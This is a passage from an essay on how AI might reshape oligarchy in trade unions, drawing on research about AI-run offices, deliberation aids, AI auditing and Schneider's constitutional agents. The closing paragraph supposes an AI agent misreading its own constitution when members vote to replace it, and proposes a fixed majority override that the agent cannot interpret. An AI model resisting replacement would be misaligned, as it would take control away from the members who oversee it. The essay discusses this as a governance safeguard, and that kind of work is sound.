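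Members of a union funded by dues would keep one of the old checks on its office, even if highly capable AI systems ran it, because they could stop paying. This check would be weaker in a union with a large endowment or a government subsidy. If the employer can replace the members with AI, a strike no longer hurts the employer, and the union loses its bargaining power even if members still fully control it.

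### The people behind the apparatus

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that AI, like markets and bureaucracies, is a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. A model connects its user with the many people whose writing it learned from, even if she believes she is dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they deny that even artificial general intelligence would bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

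If Farrell and Shalizi are right, a union with an AI office still depends on human relationships, though different ones. Somebody at the supplier decides how the system behaves by default, and somebody at the union writes its instructions and decides which reports the members see. These people can be as vain or as anxious about their careers as the officials Michels described. There may be only three or four of them instead of a building full of clerks, and the members may never meet them.

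*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that we should treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, though without claiming that they are persons or conscious. Its reason is that these systems now make consequential decisions with little human involvement, so laws that treat AI as a mere tool misidentify where power lies. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) asks how people can retain control of decisions they have delegated to machines. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, the paper regards AI agents as both institutions and actors, and proposes spreading oversight among several bodies.

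This disagreement is partly about words, but we can investigate part of it. Suppose a union's AI office recommends a poor settlement. If a manager at the company that supplies the AI can find out why and change what the system does next time, people hold the real authority, and it makes sense to ask about their motives. If the manager only approves changes that nobody has read, motives such as vanity explain little about the settlement.

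The company that He and colleagues studied is an intermediate case. A human executive set the target, and managers decided which changes could skip human review, but announcing the target had little effect by itself. Output rose mainly as each developer started using AI and then used it more, and human reviews thinned out as the volume grew. The executive's ambition may have started the process, but it does not seem to have been necessary at each later step.

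Kulveit and colleagues think we should consider not only that AI may concentrate power in a few people, but also that much power could pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally. Both could happen in one organisation if a small group of managers first used AI to free themselves from the members, then found that they could not follow the AI's work either.

### Helping ten thousand members speak

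AI might also weaken one of Michels's own premises, that thousands of people cannot deliberate together because nobody can listen to them all. An AI system could quickly read ten thousand written statements and summarize where the members agreed and disagreed. The members would then depend on that summary, as they once depended on the secretary's, but each could check it in a way that was impossible before, by looking for her own opinion. If the system had left out everyone who opposed a strike, hundreds of people would notice. Each member would find it harder to tell whether the summary had given her view its proper weight.

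A Google DeepMind trial tested part of this. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups of people in Britain write their opinions on public questions. An AI system drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those that human mediators wrote, and the groups often moved closer together in their views. The results are encouraging evidence of the system's drafting ability but weaker evidence of how it would work in a union, because the groups were small, nothing depended on the outcome, and neither the system nor the people who ran it had a stake in which statement won.

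Members could also use AI to audit their office. In the earlier example of a union with 10,000 members, no member checked a draft wage claim because checking took a day's work worth £100 and gained her only £5 on average. Suppose an AI assistant lets her check it in ten minutes, which she values at £2, and finds the mistake half the time. Her expected gain is then £2.50, which is more than the £2 her time is worth, so she has reason to check even if she cares only about her own money. Such assistants could do more against oligarchy than appeals to members' public spirit.

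Trials in scientific reviewing suggest that such audits would help but would not be enough. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, tested AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not. 49.4 per cent thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their view of a paper. An opinion survey cannot establish whether the reviews were correct, but in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 81.8 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

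That study also shows why ten thousand AI audits could be worth little more than one. A panel of three AI reviewers looked at most of the same parts of a paper as a human panel, but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. Members who all used one popular assistant would tend to find and miss the same mistakes. A few members who checked the draft themselves, or used an unusual system, could add more than the next thousand who used the popular one. The auditors would also need records that only the office could provide.

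Nathan Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves, has reluctantly come to take AI more seriously as a tool for that work. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he explains that most online groups put nearly all power in the hands of whoever runs the server, because running one takes technical skill. Even at Social.coop, a social network that its members own and govern, the technical team sometimes carries out members' decisions very slowly or not at all. He had hoped that software that applied a group's rules automatically would solve this, but it proved hard to build, and people found ways to obey the rules while defeating their purpose.

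Schneider doubts most proposals for AI in governance. He cites research by colleagues suggesting that people spend the effort they save on managing the bots, and he thinks the biases of current models undermine the claim that they are neutral. He is interested in AI agents, however, because people can instruct them in ordinary language. A community could write a constitution that anyone can read and give an agent the technical powers to carry it out. Members without technical skills could then change how the system worked by changing the text, which would remove one of experts' oldest advantages.

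Schneider proposes this but reports no trial of it. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) also discusses how to design agents that support democracy, while warning that agents could bring new threats to it. The agent has to interpret the constitution, and it may interpret the same words differently on different days. A community can tolerate this inconsistency when the agent is deciding whether a post is rude, but it is much more dangerous when the members vote to replace the agent. Schneider suggests that a large enough majority should be able to override the agent under a fixed rule. A union would be wise to put that rule in ordinary software and in its contract with the supplier, so that the agent has no part in interpreting it.
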